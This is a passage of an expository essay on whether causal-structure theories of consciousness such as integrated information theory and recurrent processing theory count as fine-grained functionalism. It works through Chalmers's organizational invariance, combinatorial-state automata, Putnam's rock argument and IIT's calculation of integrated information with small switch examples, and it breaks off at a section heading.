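# Organizational invariance and whether causal-structure theories of consciousness are fine-grained functionalism

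## Functionalism, grain and causal-structure theories

Phenomenal consciousness is subjective experience, such as the taste of chocolate, the sting of a scraped knee, or the look of something red. A system is conscious in this sense if and only if there is something it is like to be that system.

Most scientists and philosophers who study consciousness accept that it depends in some regular way on what happens in the brain, but they dispute which features of the brain matter. Perhaps the chemistry matters, in which case a silicon machine could never have experiences. Or perhaps only the organization matters, meaning the pattern in which the brain's parts act on one another, and any material that could carry the same pattern would do. In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, the philosopher David Chalmers (1995) defended a strong version of this second view, the principle of organizational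 invariance, which holds that two systems with the same fine-grained causal organization have the same experiences. Two scientific theories, integrated information theory (IIT) and recurrent processing theory (RPT), also tie consciousness to the way parts act on one another. Yet many writers count IIT in particular as an opponent of functionalism, the tradition to which Chalmers's principle belongs. Whether the opposition is real, and what it is about, depends on a few distinctions that are easy to confuse.

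### Functionalism and computation

Functionalism is the view that mental states depend on causal roles and not on the material that fills them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a mental state's role as its causal relations to sensory stimulation, other mental states and behaviour. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, compare this to the way anything that pumps blood is a heart, whether it is made of muscle or titanium. On this view, pain is roughly the state that bodily damage causes and that in turn causes distress, a wish for it to stop, and wincing. In humans, the firing of certain nerve fibres might play this role. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, a silicon-based state plays it in Martians, and on a functionalist account those Martians are in pain too. Philosophers use the term multiple realizability for the idea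 that different physical states can fill the same role.

Functionalism takes account of internal states as well as outward behaviour. The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined "super-Spartans" who feel pain but have trained themselves never to show it. A strict behaviourist has to deny that they are in pain, but a functionalist can accept that they are. Inside the super-Spartan, one state still registers the damage and produces a desire for relief, while another holds back the scream.

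Computational functionalism is the narrower thesis that performing the right computation is sufficient for consciousness. A standard objection is that a simulated brain would feel nothing, just as a simulated hurricane makes nothing wet. Chandaria and colleagues reply that a simulated pocket calculator really does add. Addition depends only on the steps carried out, whereas a hurricane's effects depend on its physical material. Computational functionalists think consciousness is like addition in this respect. The objection requires it to be like a hurricane instead, and neither comparison by itself proves which view is right.

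A functionalist need not accept computational functionalism. A biological functionalist, for example, might hold that the role of pain includes its effects on hormones and the body's self-regulation, and that no amount of data processing fills that role. Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, point out that "computational functionalism" can itself mean either that producing the right outputs from the right inputs suffices for consciousness or that following the right procedure does.

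### Grain

Two sorting programs illustrate the difference between those claims. Both start with the list 4, 2, 3, 1. Bubble sort goes through the list comparing neighbours, swaps any pair in the wrong order, and repeats this until no swaps are needed. The first pass produces 2, 3, 1, 4, and two more passes finish the sort. Merge sort splits the list into halves, sorts each half to get 2, 4 and 1, 3, and then combines them by repeatedly taking the smaller of the two front numbers. Both programs output 1, 2, 3, 4, and their outputs also match for every other list.

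Two devices that sort lists by different steps perform the same function if we describe them only as turning lists into sorted lists, but different functions if we describe their intermediate steps. At a still finer level of description, even the same bubble sort program runs differently on two makes of computer, and differently again if a clerk carries it out with index cards.

Grain is how finely a description divides a system into parts, states and time steps. Chalmers defines a functional organization by its parts, the states each part can take, and how each part's next state depends on inputs and the present states of the other parts. This definition doesn't specify how small the parts should be. A brain has a two-part organization if each hemisphere is treated as one part, and a much more detailed organization if each neuron is.

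A functionalist who says that consciousness depends on function also has to say at what grain. Chandaria and colleagues propose looking for the coarsest description that still keeps everything relevant to consciousness. A coarser description would group together systems whose experiences differ, and a finer one would separate systems over details that make no difference to experience. They concede that a single critical grain is an idealization, since a theory may place necessary conditions at several grains.

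### Three ways of being the same

Suppose someone wants a device with a button and a lamp that lights at every fourth press. Here are two ways to build it, each with two switches that can be off (0) or on (1). In both, the lamp lights when a press returns both switches to off.

| Presses | Binary counter (left, right) | Ring counter (left, right) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
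| 2 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
| 3 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 4 | 0, 0 (lamp) | 0, 0 (lamp) |

**Input-output equivalence** holds when two systems give the same outputs for every sequence of inputs. The two counters are equivalent in this sense, and both are equivalent to a larger device with three switches that counts to eight and lights its lamp at both four and eight.

**Whole-state equivalence** holds when the overall states of two systems follow one another in the same pattern, whatever the parts do. The binary counter and the ring counter are also equivalent in this sense, because each cycles through four overall states, which are paired one to one in the rows of the table. The larger device is not equivalent to either of them, because its cycle has eight states.

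**Component equivalence** holds when the parts of one system map one to one onto the parts of another so that each part depends on the others in the same way, perhaps through intermediaries. The two small counters are not component equivalent. In the binary counter, the right switch flips at every press regardless of the left, and the left switch flips only if the right one was on. In the ring counter, each switch's new position depends only on where the other was. The left switch moves to the right's previous position, and the right switch moves to the opposite of the left's. No pairing of the switches preserves these dependencies, because the binary counter has a switch that changes independently of the other and the ring counter does not. A ring counter built from relays, however, is component equivalent to one built from transistors, or to one in which two people raise and lower their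 arms.

The definitions run from loosest to strictest. Systems with matching components, started in matching states, will also match in their overall states and outputs, ignoring any extra steps that intermediaries add. The reverse does not hold, as the counters show. Chalmers (2012), in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, gives the main reason for preferring the strictest of the three. A physical system can match a machine whose state is a single label just by going through the right succession of overall states, but to match a machine whose state is a list of substates, it needs separate parts that interact in the right way, which far fewer physical systems have.

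All three equivalences concern what a system would do from any state and under any input, not just what it actually does. A film of the ring counter shows the right states in the right order, but pressing the counter's button has no effect on the film. Without this condition the equivalences would be nearly useless, because one can label a rock's successive states over almost any ten minutes so that the labels follow some program.

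A construction in Kanai and Ma's *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) shows how much the looser definitions leave out. It treats two states of a system as one functional state if the system would respond identically from either of them to every possible future series of inputs. The device that counts to eight then has only four functional states, because the state after one press and the state after five have the same future. In general, any two systems with the same complete input-output behaviour have the same structure, even if one of them is a gigantic lookup table that stores a response for every history of inputs. Kanai and Ma had earlier offered this structure as a definition of functional states. They are functionalists, and for functionalist reasons they now think it misses internal differences that consciousness may well depend on, so they want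 a definition that also covers what happens when someone intervenes on the system's internal parts.

A digital computer that simulates a small network will later call for a fourth and stricter kind of equivalence.

### Two causal-structure theories

*The Unfolding Argument* (Doerig, Schurger and colleagues, 2019) introduced the name "causal structure theories" for theories on which a system is conscious if its elements interact in the right way. Its two examples are IIT and RPT.

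The neuroscientist Victor Lamme proposed RPT. When an image reaches the eye, signals first sweep forward through the visual areas, from those that register simple features to those that register complex ones. According to RPT, this forward sweep is unconscious, and experience begins when the higher areas send signals back and alter activity in the lower ones, forming a loop, though exactly what counts as a loop is hard to specify. The supporting experiments compared activity in the primary visual cortex when people did and did not see a figure. When people saw the figure, extra activity appeared after about a tenth of a second, which the researchers attributed to feedback. This activity was missing when a second image masked the figure or when the subject was under anaesthesia.

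IIT, which Giulio Tononi first proposed in 2004, starts from experience rather than the brain. Its proponents list features that they think every experience has, such as being unified and specific, and then ask what a physical system must be like to have those features. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) answers that the system must have cause-effect power over itself and as a whole. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness* illustrates this with a digital camera. Each light sensor responds to its own patch of the scene without affecting its neighbours, so the picture is a whole only for somebody looking at it, whereas neurons in a brain act on one another. IIT measures how far a system constrains itself as a whole, and from these measures it derives a "cause-effect structure" meant to match the experience in detail. *Integrated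 information theory* (2026) stresses that this structure differs from causal structure in the ordinary sense of which parts physically act on which.

IIT requires that every part of a conscious whole be able to affect the rest and be affected by it. The binary counter fails this requirement because its left switch has no effect on its right switch. The ring counter meets at least this requirement whenever someone presses the button.

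Chandaria and colleagues explain that, under IIT, a silicon chip with the same intrinsic causal structure as a biological network would have the same consciousness. RPT requires feedback, but nothing in its basic idea restricts feedback to neurons. Both theories therefore seem to make consciousness depend on the pattern of causal interaction and not on the material, which sounds like functionalism. Chandaria and colleagues conclude that IIT is a form of functionalism, which they call "intrinsic causal-structure functionalism". They say RPT can be read as either a computational theory or a theory of physical causal structure.

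Most other sources classify IIT as non-functionalist. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the theory's starting points rule out functionalism. Shanahan (2015), in *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence*, criticized the "anti-functionalist stance" of certain IIT advocates, who infer that even a human-level AI on conventional hardware could not be conscious. Kanai and Ma write of "IIT-style anti-functionalism", and Campero and colleagues place IIT among the objections to computational functionalism that concern physical implementation. The classification of RPT is less clear, but Doerig and colleagues contrast IIT and RPT with theories that explain consciousness by brain functions, each of which many patterns of wiring could perform.

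Some of this disagreement is plainly verbal. IIT, RPT and Chalmers's view are all anti-functionalist if "function" means input-output behaviour, but that label is much less obviously right if it means causal role at whatever grain matters. The dispute may not be entirely verbal, though, because IIT and Chalmers's view also have different implications for whether particular machines are conscious.

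### Material and architecture

The word "substrate" is also ambiguous. It can mean a system's material, such as carbon or silicon, or its architecture, the way its physical parts connect. Rebuilding the ring counter with transistors instead of relays changes only its material, while rewiring the same two relays as a binary counter changes only its architecture.

According to IIT, consciousness depends on a system's physical architecture but not on the material it is made of. An ordinary processor and a neuromorphic chip, whose circuits physically imitate the connections of a neural network, may both be made of silicon and run the same algorithm, yet they can receive very different scores under IIT. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the integration that IIT requires as "physical, not merely functional", where "physical" refers to physical connections rather than biological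 material.

Even independence from material comes in degrees. Several materials could carry an organization without every material being able to. Mogensen notes in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that Chalmers's principle is only the conditional claim that if a system shares the organization of a conscious system, it shares its experiences. The principle would remain true even if the laws of nature allowed only neurons and their supporting cells to carry that organization.

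### Identity and law

The claim that experience depends on organization also has a stronger and a weaker version. The stronger claim is that experience is identical to organization, so being in pain is having a state that plays the pain role, and no possible world contains the role without the pain. The weaker claim is that organization determines experience by a law of nature, somewhat as mass determines gravitational attraction. Chalmers argues only for the weaker claim, which he calls nonreductive functionalism. His arguments leave open whether an exact functional duplicate of a person might feel nothing under different laws.

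IIT makes an identity claim, but with its own cause-effect structure in the place where a reductive functionalist would put a functional role. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account, it is too weak to say even that the physical structure generates consciousness, since the two are one and the same. (Chandaria and colleagues mention a milder formulation, on which the structure merely corresponds to the experience.)

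Whether organization is tied to experience by identity or by law matters a great deal to the metaphysics of mind but has little bearing on which machines are conscious. Campero and colleagues observe that even if dualism is true, the right computational organization might suffice for consciousness by psychophysical law. In the actual world, an identity and a reliable law both imply that systems with the same relevant organization have the same experiences. So when Chalmers and a defender of IIT disagree about a particular computer, the disagreement must come from which organization they think is relevant or whether they think the computer has it, not from how strongly they think organization is tied to experience.

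## Chalmers's principle of organizational invariance

To answer the question of which organization matters, Chalmers starts from copies of systems that are already conscious. He claims that a silicon copy of someone looking at a ripe tomato, if it matched them at a fine enough grain, would also see the tomato, and see it in the same red. This excludes two possibilities that critics of functionalism had raised about qualia, the felt qualities of experience. A perfect functional copy might have no qualia at all (absent qualia), or it might have different ones, such as blue where the original has red (inverted qualia).

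### Functional isomorphs

A physical system has a given functional organization if it can be divided into the right number of parts, each with the right number of states, and the parts affect one another in the way the organization specifies. It doesn't matter what the parts are or what their states consist in.

The principle covers some very odd copies of a brain. The philosopher Ned Block imagined the population of China organized to mirror a brain, and John Searle imagined a copy made of water pipes and wind machines. Both thought it absurd that such a system would have experiences. Chalmers replies that it seems just as absurd for a hundred billion neurons to produce experience, and yet they do, so the strangeness of these systems is weak evidence against the principle. This reply only removes an objection, and for positive support he relies on thought experiments about replacing neurons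 one at a time.

Chalmers calls two systems functional isomorphs when they share an organization at a fine enough grain and are in corresponding states. He requires corresponding states because someone asleep may have the same organization as a twin who is awake, but not the same experiences.

Chalmers calls a description "fine enough" if it is detailed enough to determine what the system is able and disposed to do. A description of the brain as two interacting hemispheres is far too coarse. He thinks a description at the level of neurons is probably sufficient, and that a coarser one might be. If other brain cells, such as glia, turn out to help produce these abilities and dispositions, they count as parts too.

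The principle includes a clause about behaviour because Chalmers's thought experiments need a copy that says and judges exactly what the original does, so that any difference in experience would leave the copy wrong about its own mind. The clause also fits his general approach to the brain. Francis Crick and Christof Koch had proposed that experience is linked to 40-hertz oscillations in the cortex. Chalmers replies in *The Conscious Mind* (1996) that all the evidence for such a link depends on what subjects can report or act on, so we have reason to connect the oscillations with experience only insofar as they help make information available for controlling behaviour.

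### Why the functionalism is nonreductive

Chalmers calls his functionalism nonreductive because he doesn't identify experience with organization. His arguments could not support that stronger claim, for two reasons.

First, they end in an implausible result, not a contradiction. If organization did not determine experience, a rational person with a partly silicon brain could be hopelessly wrong about what they were experiencing. Chalmers thinks this is coherent but very unlikely to happen in our world.

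The second reason would hold even if the scenario were contradictory. It would then be necessarily true that if one system with a given organization sees red, every system with that organization does. But this conditional would also be true in a world where neither brains nor their copies see anything. To conclude that the organization is sufficient for seeing red, we also need to know that some system with that organization does see red, which we know from our own case rather than by logic.

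The principle is a claim about the laws of nature, so it is compatible with both physicalism and property dualism. Property dualism is the view that experiences are features of the world beyond the physical ones, and that physical processes produce them according to laws of nature.

The principle is conditional, so we cannot use it to determine whether a machine is conscious unless the machine has the same organization as something we already take to be conscious. Chalmers acknowledges this. He would like to know which organizations give rise to experience, and he hopes for a more fundamental theory that would imply the principle.

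### Causal topology

Chalmers states the idea more formally in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, which he wrote in 1993 and published almost two decades later. He defines a system's causal topology as the pattern of interaction among its parts, regardless of what the parts are made of or how the links between them work. Moving or stretching a system preserves its causal topology. So does replacing a neuron with a chip that responds in the same way to the same signals, or replacing a mechanical link in a telephone exchange with an electrical one.

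A property is an organizational invariant if it survives every change of this kind. Most properties are not organizational invariants. An aeroplane moved to the ground can keep the causal topology it had in the air, but it is no longer flying. If everything involved in digestion is gradually replaced with bits of metal that interact in the same pattern, digestion stops, because no food is being broken down. A tube of toothpaste is no longer a tube of toothpaste if its contents are replaced with peanut butter.

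Chalmers claims that mental properties, by contrast, are invariants of causal topology, and he defends this in two ways. Its causal role is plausibly what makes something a belief or a case of learning, so any system with the same causal topology will have the same beliefs and learn the same things, apart from whatever the surroundings contribute. Knowing that it is raining, for example, also requires that it be raining. Chalmers doesn't think that a causal role makes something an experience, so for experience he has to rely on the neuron-replacement arguments. Someone who rejects those arguments can accept everything he writes about causal topology and still deny that experience is an invariant of it.

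### A two-part machine

To define causal topology precisely, Chalmers uses an abstract machine called a combinatorial-state automaton (CSA). Its state is a list of substates, one for each part. Each part has a rule that determines its next substate from the current list of substates and the inputs. The more familiar finite-state automaton (FSA) has a single undivided state, like the position of a pointer on a dial.

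Kanai and Ma supply a conveniently small example. It has two parts, x and y, and an input, u, each of which can be 0 or 1. The rules are:

x' = y

y' = x XOR u

The prime marks the value at the next step, and XOR ("exclusive or") gives 1 when exactly one of the two values is 1. So x copies y, and y copies x if the input is 0 and takes the opposite of x if the input is 1. The output is the value of x. The system has four states and two possible inputs, so it has eight transitions.

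| State now (x, y) | Next state if u = 0 | Next state if u = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |

While the input stays at 0, the two parts swap values at every step. If it stays at 1, they go through the same cycle as the ring counter under repeated presses.

A physical device implements this CSA if there is a mapping from its physical states to the states in the table that makes every entry true. Chalmers stipulates that each part must have its own region of the device, so one region holds x and another holds y. Each region needs two groups of physical states, such as high and low voltages, to count as 1 and 0. Then, if the device is in a state that maps to (0, 1) and receives an input that maps to 1, it must reliably move to a state that maps to (1, 1). The same goes for the other seven entries, including any that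 never come up. A run that starts at (0, 0) with a constant input of 1 visits all four states but uses only four of the eight transitions, so a record of it would check only half the table. An engineer could check the rest by setting the two regions by hand and observing the result. Kanai and Ma likewise require of their own version, which has a register for each variable, that forcing a new value onto a register changes the later states as the rules specify. The registers can be silicon flip-flops, memory cells or any other stable medium.

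A programmer can easily get this slightly wrong by writing "set x to y" and then "set y to x XOR u". The second instruction uses the new value of x, but the rule calls for the old one. From (0, 1) with an input of 0, the program therefore goes to (1, 1) instead of (1, 0). Programmers usually fix this by keeping the old value of x in a temporary store until both updates are complete. That gives the right table, but the device now has an extra part and takes extra steps.

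### Why an undivided state is not enough

Suppose we relabel the four states A, B, C and D and ignore their parts. The table then describes an FSA, which many more devices implement. One is a dial with four positions and a mechanism that moves the pointer according to the table. Nothing in the dial corresponds to x acting on y.

A second device also has two parts, p and q, but they are wired differently. Its rules are p' = p XOR q and q' = q XOR u, and its output is p. With a constant input of 1, this is the binary counter under repeated presses. If p matches x, and q is 1 exactly when x and y differ, this machine and Kanai and Ma's go through matching overall states and give the same outputs for every series of inputs. But in Kanai and Ma's machine each part affects the other, and here p has no effect on q. The two machines therefore have the same FSA description but different CSA descriptions.

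This depends on the requirement of separate regions. Without it, we could define x as 1 whenever the dial's pointer is at C or D, and y as 1 whenever it is at B or D, and the dial would count as two interacting parts. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, shows that, in general, if a "part" can be any grouping of a system's overall states, implementing a CSA is no harder than implementing the corresponding FSA.

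CSAs also handle cases without inputs or outputs better than FSAs do. Someone who is blind, deaf and completely paralysed may have neither, but that doesn't show that they have no mind. An FSA without inputs is just a chain of states that eventually loops, possibly with a few other chains alongside it, which is far too simple to describe a mind. A CSA without inputs can still capture all the ways one neuron's state would affect the others.

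### Putnam's rock

Hilary Putnam argued in an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988) that every ordinary open system implements every finite automaton. If so, and if implementing the right automaton is enough for having a mind, then a rock has a mind. Putnam concluded that computational functionalism could not be the basis for a theory of mind.

His construction starts with a rock that is exposed to signals from its changing surroundings, so it is never in exactly the same total physical state twice. To map the rock from 12:00 to 12:07 onto an automaton that alternates between two states, A and B, he defines A as any state the rock passes through in the first, third, fifth or seventh minute, and B as any state it passes through in the other minutes. The rock then goes through the sequence ABABABA, just as the automaton does. The same method works for any automaton without inputs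 and any stretch of time.

Chalmers objects that the rock has the wrong dispositions. He doesn't rest his case on how unnatural these groupings are, since it is hard to draw an objective line between natural and unnatural groupings. If the rock's surroundings had been slightly different at 12:03, it might have ended up in a state with no label, so even the transitions it did make were unreliable. And if the automaton has further states that never came up, such as a C that leads to D, nothing about the rock corresponds to them. The rock therefore matches only the trace of a single run of the automaton.

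Chalmers then shows that a rock avoids this objection if it contains a clock and a dial. A clock is anything that goes through a series of distinct states whatever happens around it, and a dial is anything that stays in whichever of its many positions it starts in. (Marks on the rock could serve as the dial.) The state "clock at 3, dial at 1" leads reliably to "clock at 4, dial at 1". With the dial in one position, we can pair successive clock states with successive states of the automaton, and we can use other dial positions for any states that this series misses. Every transition the automaton requires then holds reliably, so anything with a clock and a dial implements every FSA that takes no input.

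Inputs make this labelling harder, because the clock's states don't depend on them. But a system that keeps a complete record of its inputs never reaches the same state through two different sequences of inputs, so the labelling works again, provided that the system already gives the right outputs. Chalmers considers two automata that output zero whatever number they receive. One does nothing else, while the other first works out whether the number is prime. With a dial and a record of its inputs, the first also implements the second. If minds depended on FSAs, functionalism would be very close to behaviourism, because any two people with the same behavioural dispositions would be mentally alike as long as each had a dial and a record of their inputs.

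The trick fails for CSAs because their parts have to vary independently. Suppose each part in a fake implementation of a three-part CSA keeps its own record of the inputs. The first part's next state would depend only on its own record and the new input, but in the CSA it also depends on the other two parts. If we combine the first part's state with different states of the others, its next state will almost certainly be labeled wrongly. To get every combination right without the proper wiring, each part would have to record the states of all three parts at every step. The records would triple in length each time, so after a hundred steps they would be about 5 × 10^47 times their original length.

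A system is also unlikely to match a complicated CSA by luck. If each of the eight transitions in the two-part machine were set at random, with the labels already fixed, the chance of getting all eight right would be 1 in 65,536. A CSA with a thousand parts and ten states per part has at least 10^1000 transitions, each with at least 10^1000 possible results.

So the rock objection fails against CSAs, at least for any system that could physically exist. Chalmers admits that the machine with ever-growing records, if it could exist, would satisfy his definition even though it shouldn't. He suggests that a genuine implementation might need a uniform mechanism behind each transition, but he leaves the details for later.

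Making implementation depend on what would have happened raises a puzzle, which Chalmers notes and attributes to the philosopher Tim Maudlin. Suppose someone blocks a connection in a part of the system that is currently doing nothing. Some of the required conditionals are now false, so the system no longer implements the same automaton, even though all its actual activity continues as before. Could that change or remove its experience? Maudlin thought not, and argued from such cases that computation is not the basis of the mind. Chalmers grants that the argument needs a full treatment, which he does not give there. Dropping the conditionals would avoid the puzzle, but would require another answer to the objection about the rock.

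With these reservations, Chalmers argues from his view about organization to a form of computational functionalism. A CSA can describe any pattern of interaction among parts with finitely many relevant states, and whatever implements the CSA has that pattern. If experience depends only on that pattern, implementing the CSA is sufficient for experience. Chalmers isn't greatly worried by the brain's continuous quantities, since background noise would swamp any difference in, say, the tenth decimal place. He therefore expects a suitably designed simulation of a brain to be conscious.

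### Intermediaries, timing and extra parts

The rule y' = x XOR u specifies how y depends on x, but not the physical process that connects them. Two devices with the same table can therefore work differently. In one, a wire might run from x through a logic gate to y. In the other, a processor might read x, do the calculation and write the result into y, so that x never acts on y directly.

Chalmers's examples suggest that he would count both. He imagines little people taking over the work of individual neurons, then combining their jobs until one person does everything by updating written records of each neuron's state. He thinks the organization survives among the marks on paper, and that the worker only helps the causation along. But his formal definition requires a separate physical region for each component of the system's state. A computer with virtual memory can violate this requirement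 by moving a value from place to place and using a pointer to keep track of it. Chalmers thinks such machines should qualify and mentions two ways to include them. He could loosen the requirement, or he could treat the machine as implementing a more complicated CSA that includes the pointers and stands in a suitable mathematical relation to the original. He works out neither, so the case for ordinary computers rests partly on an unfinished definition.

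The principle is also vague about timing, since a CSA's steps have an order but no duration. Chalmers treats much faster and much slower systems as isomorphs. He admits that one of his arguments doesn't apply to them directly, because a slow circuit would not work properly in a fast brain, but it does apply once we slow the whole brain down to match. The only remaining possibility is that a change of speed alone could alter experience, which strikes him as arbitrary. Counting slower systems as isomorphs is in some tension with the clause about behaviour, because a brain running a thousand times slower than ours would lack our behavioural capacities, such as catching a ball or following a conversation, unless everything around it slowed down too.

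A system implements a CSA as long as it has some suitable set of parts, whatever else it contains. The programmer's temporary store therefore doesn't prevent the system from implementing the two-part machine. This also means that most systems implement many automata at once, and Chalmers accepts that a single object could have more than one mind, as when one computer runs two sufficiently complex AI programs. He suggests that, strictly speaking, mental properties belong to a system paired with a particular CSA.

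That works well for two separate programs but less well for automata that overlap. If all the neurons in a brain implement a CSA rich enough for a mind, then presumably all but one of them do too, with the missing neuron counted as a source of input. There are billions of ways to leave out one neuron, and nothing in Chalmers's account determines whether they amount to one mind or billions, whereas IIT has a rule for such cases.

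### Who chooses the parts

According to Chalmers, observers can choose which automaton to look for, but their choice does not affect whether the system implements it. He sees no need for a single correct mapping from an object to "the" computation it performs.

Kanai and Ma think that consciousness requires something stricter. They distinguish implementing a computation, which requires only a suitable mapping, from intrinsically realizing it. For intrinsic realization, the states in the mapping must be distinctions that affect how the system responds to disturbances, rather than groupings imposed by an observer. Physical processes inside the system must carry the transitions, and interventions must change them in lawful ways. Renaming the variables must make no difference, and states must be distinguished by their causal roles rather than their interpretations. Kanai and Ma also require closure,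 which means that the present state's group, the input and any intervention must together determine which group comes next.

If we track only y in the two-part machine, this way of dividing up the machine's states is not closed, because y's next value depends on x. In the rewired machine, tracking only q satisfies closure, because q's next value depends only on q and the input. Tracking p and q together also satisfies it.

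Closure therefore rules out some arbitrary choices of grain but still leaves more than one option. Kanai and Ma acknowledge this. They define realization at whatever intrinsic grain one chooses, and they treat the question of which grain matters to consciousness as a separate one.

### Whether behaviour fixes the grain

Chalmers's clause about behaviour only partly answers that question, because it sets a minimum level of detail but no maximum. If a description in terms of neurons determines what a brain is disposed to do, so does a description in terms of molecules. And if the principle holds for neurons, it also holds for molecules, because brains that match molecule for molecule also match neuron for neuron. The difficult question is how coarse the description can be. A coarser description brings more systems under the principle, which makes it a bolder claim.

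On a literal reading, the grain can be very coarse. The dial, the machine with x and y, and the machine with p and q can all give the same outputs for the same inputs. If we describe each of them as a single part with four states, that description determines everything it will ever output. We could likewise describe a brain as a single part with an astronomical number of states, and the description would determine all of its behaviour. Chalmers cites a theorem, much like Kanai and Ma's result about lookup tables, that any two FSAs with the same input-output behaviour implement a common, simpler one. If that simpler automaton were "fine enough", a lookup table would be a functional isomorph of anyone whose behaviour it matched, and organizational invariance would become behaviourism.

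Chalmers plainly doesn't intend this. He gives up FSAs as a basis for minds partly to avoid it, and he allows that a giant lookup table might behave like a person without having a mind. He words the requirement differently in the computational paper, where causal topology must be fine enough to determine the causation of behaviour and not merely the behaviour. This is closer to what he needs, but the cause of a remark could be a set of neurons, a region of cortex or the state of the whole brain, depending on how we describe it.

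Mogensen notices a similar looseness in the neuron-replacement thought experiment. Replacing pieces of the brain larger than single neurons might also preserve its behavioural capacities, and if it did, it would preserve the brain's fine-grained organization on Chalmers's definition. If a single chip replaced a cubic millimetre of cortex and sent out the same signals in response to the same inputs, the brain would behave as before, but any loops among the replaced neurons might be gone.

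The behaviour clause therefore doesn't specify a single grain. Chalmers's arguments most directly support a neuron-level version of the principle, since they work by replacing neurons with parts that do the same local job. Coarser versions may also be true, but they need separate arguments, particularly if consciousness depends on the loops that a coarser copy can leave out.

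## How integrated information theory reads a system's causal structure

A brain implements many automata at once, and Chalmers's principle doesn't determine which of them has the experiences. IIT includes a procedure for determining this, which identifies the parts of a system that belong to a conscious whole from the ways the parts affect one another.

The theory's axioms are that experience exists and that every experience is intrinsic (it exists for itself), specific, unitary, definite and structured. IIT turns each axiom into a requirement on a physical system's cause-effect power, its ability both to be affected and to have effects.

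### Choosing units and recording transitions

To apply IIT, we first choose the system's units, such as switches, logic gates or neurons, which we must be able to observe and set to each of their possible states. We then set the whole system to one state, record its state one time step later, and repeat this until we know the probability of each outcome. Doing this for every state gives us the transition probability matrix (TPM), a table of how likely each next state is after we set the system to a given state. A system of ten two-state units has 1,024 states to test, and one with twenty has more than a million.

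We have to set the states because a system left alone may never enter most of them. IIT also assumes that, given the system's present state, the units' next states are independent of one another, so each probability in the system's TPM is the product of the separate probabilities for its units.

Two systems, a mutual pair and a one-way pair, each have two switches, A and B. In the mutual pair, each switch copies the other. In the one-way pair, B copies A, while A keeps its own position. Both pairs are deterministic, so each pair's transition probability matrix (TPM) lists which state follows each state.

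| State now (A, B) | Next state, mutual pair | Next state, one-way pair |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The units under study are usually part of a larger set, and IIT treats the rest as background. To calculate effects, we hold the background units at their current states. To calculate causes, we average over the states they might have been in a moment earlier, weighting each by its probability given the current state.

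### The cause and effect that a system specifies

The next step is to find which past state and which future state the system's current state bears on most strongly. On the effect side, the formula in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* amounts to this:

ii(s → e) = p(e | s) × log₂ [ p(e | s) / p(e) ]

Here ii is intrinsic information, s is the current state and e is a possible next state. The probability that the system goes to e when we set it to s is p(e | s), and p(e) is the unweighted average probability of e over all the states we could set the system to. The logarithm measures how much being in s raises the chance of e. The factor in front of it, called selectivity, reduces ii when s could lead to several states.

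The formula for causes is similar:

ii(c → s) = p(c | s) × log₂ [ p(s | c) / p(s) ]

Here c is a possible previous state, p(s | c) is the probability that c leads to s, and p(s) is the average of that probability over all possible previous states. The term p(c | s) is the probability that the system came from c, given that it is now in s. We calculate it from the TPM with Bayes's rule, assuming that all previous states were equally likely to begin with.

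The system's effect state, ê, is the e with the highest score, and its cause state, ĉ, is the c with the highest score. The scores are in intrinsic bits, or "ibits".

Suppose both switches in the mutual pair are at 1. The next state is certain to be (1, 1), so p(e | s) is 1. Only one of the four possible starting states leads there, so p(e) is 1/4. The effect information is therefore 1 × log₂ 4, or 2 ibits. The cause information is also 2 ibits, since (1, 1) can only have come from (1, 1).

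In the one-way pair, two of the four starting states lead to (1, 1), so the effect information is only 1 ibit. The cause information is half an ibit, because the system is equally likely to have come from (1, 0) or (1, 1), which halves the selectivity. The pair still has some causal power over itself.

Noise and redundancy both lower cause and effect information. *System Integrated Information* (Marshall, Grasso and colleagues, 2022) describes four interconnected units with different fixed rules, for which the cause and effect information are both 4 ibits. If one unit follows its rule only 60% of the time, both figures fall to 1.95 ibits. If that unit is instead reliable but has the same rule as another unit, the effect information is 3 ibits and the cause information is 1.5 ibits. Two different pasts could then have led to the present state, and some futures can no longer occur.

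### The weakest cut

A collection of unconnected switches could score well on intrinsic information if each switch affected itself. IIT therefore compares the intact system with versions in which some connections between its parts carry random noise. Each way of dividing the system and choosing which connections to replace is a partition. The loss it causes on each side is:

φ(effect) = p(ê | s) × log₂ [ p(ê | s) / q(ê | s) ]

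φ(cause) = p(ĉ | s) × log₂ [ p(s | ĉ) / q(s | ĉ) ]

Here q is the same probability as p, but calculated after the partition. If a partition makes the state more probable, the loss counts as zero. For each partition we keep the smaller of the two values, since IIT requires a whole to have both causes and effects within itself.

System integrated information (φs) is the loss from the least damaging partition. To find that partition, we divide each partition's loss by the number of connections it could have cut. Without this adjustment, a partition that separates one unit from the rest would usually look the least damaging because it cuts so few connections. The adjustment lets Marshall and colleagues find the natural break between two large clusters joined by a few units. We use the adjusted loss only to choose the partition, and φs is the undivided loss.

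In the mutual pair, replacing the signal from A to B with noise lowers the probability that B will be at 1 from 1 to 1/2, a loss of log₂ 2, or 1 ibit. Cutting the other connection causes the same loss. Cutting both lowers the probability of (1, 1) to 1/4, a loss of 2 ibits. The three partitions therefore tie at 1 ibit per connection cut. IIT's rule for such ties selects the partition with the larger total loss, so φs is 2 ibits.

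In the one-way pair, cutting the connection from B to A changes nothing, because A never depended on B. The loss is zero, so φs is zero. It is also zero in any system where some group of units cannot affect the rest, or cannot be affected by it.

### Which set of units counts

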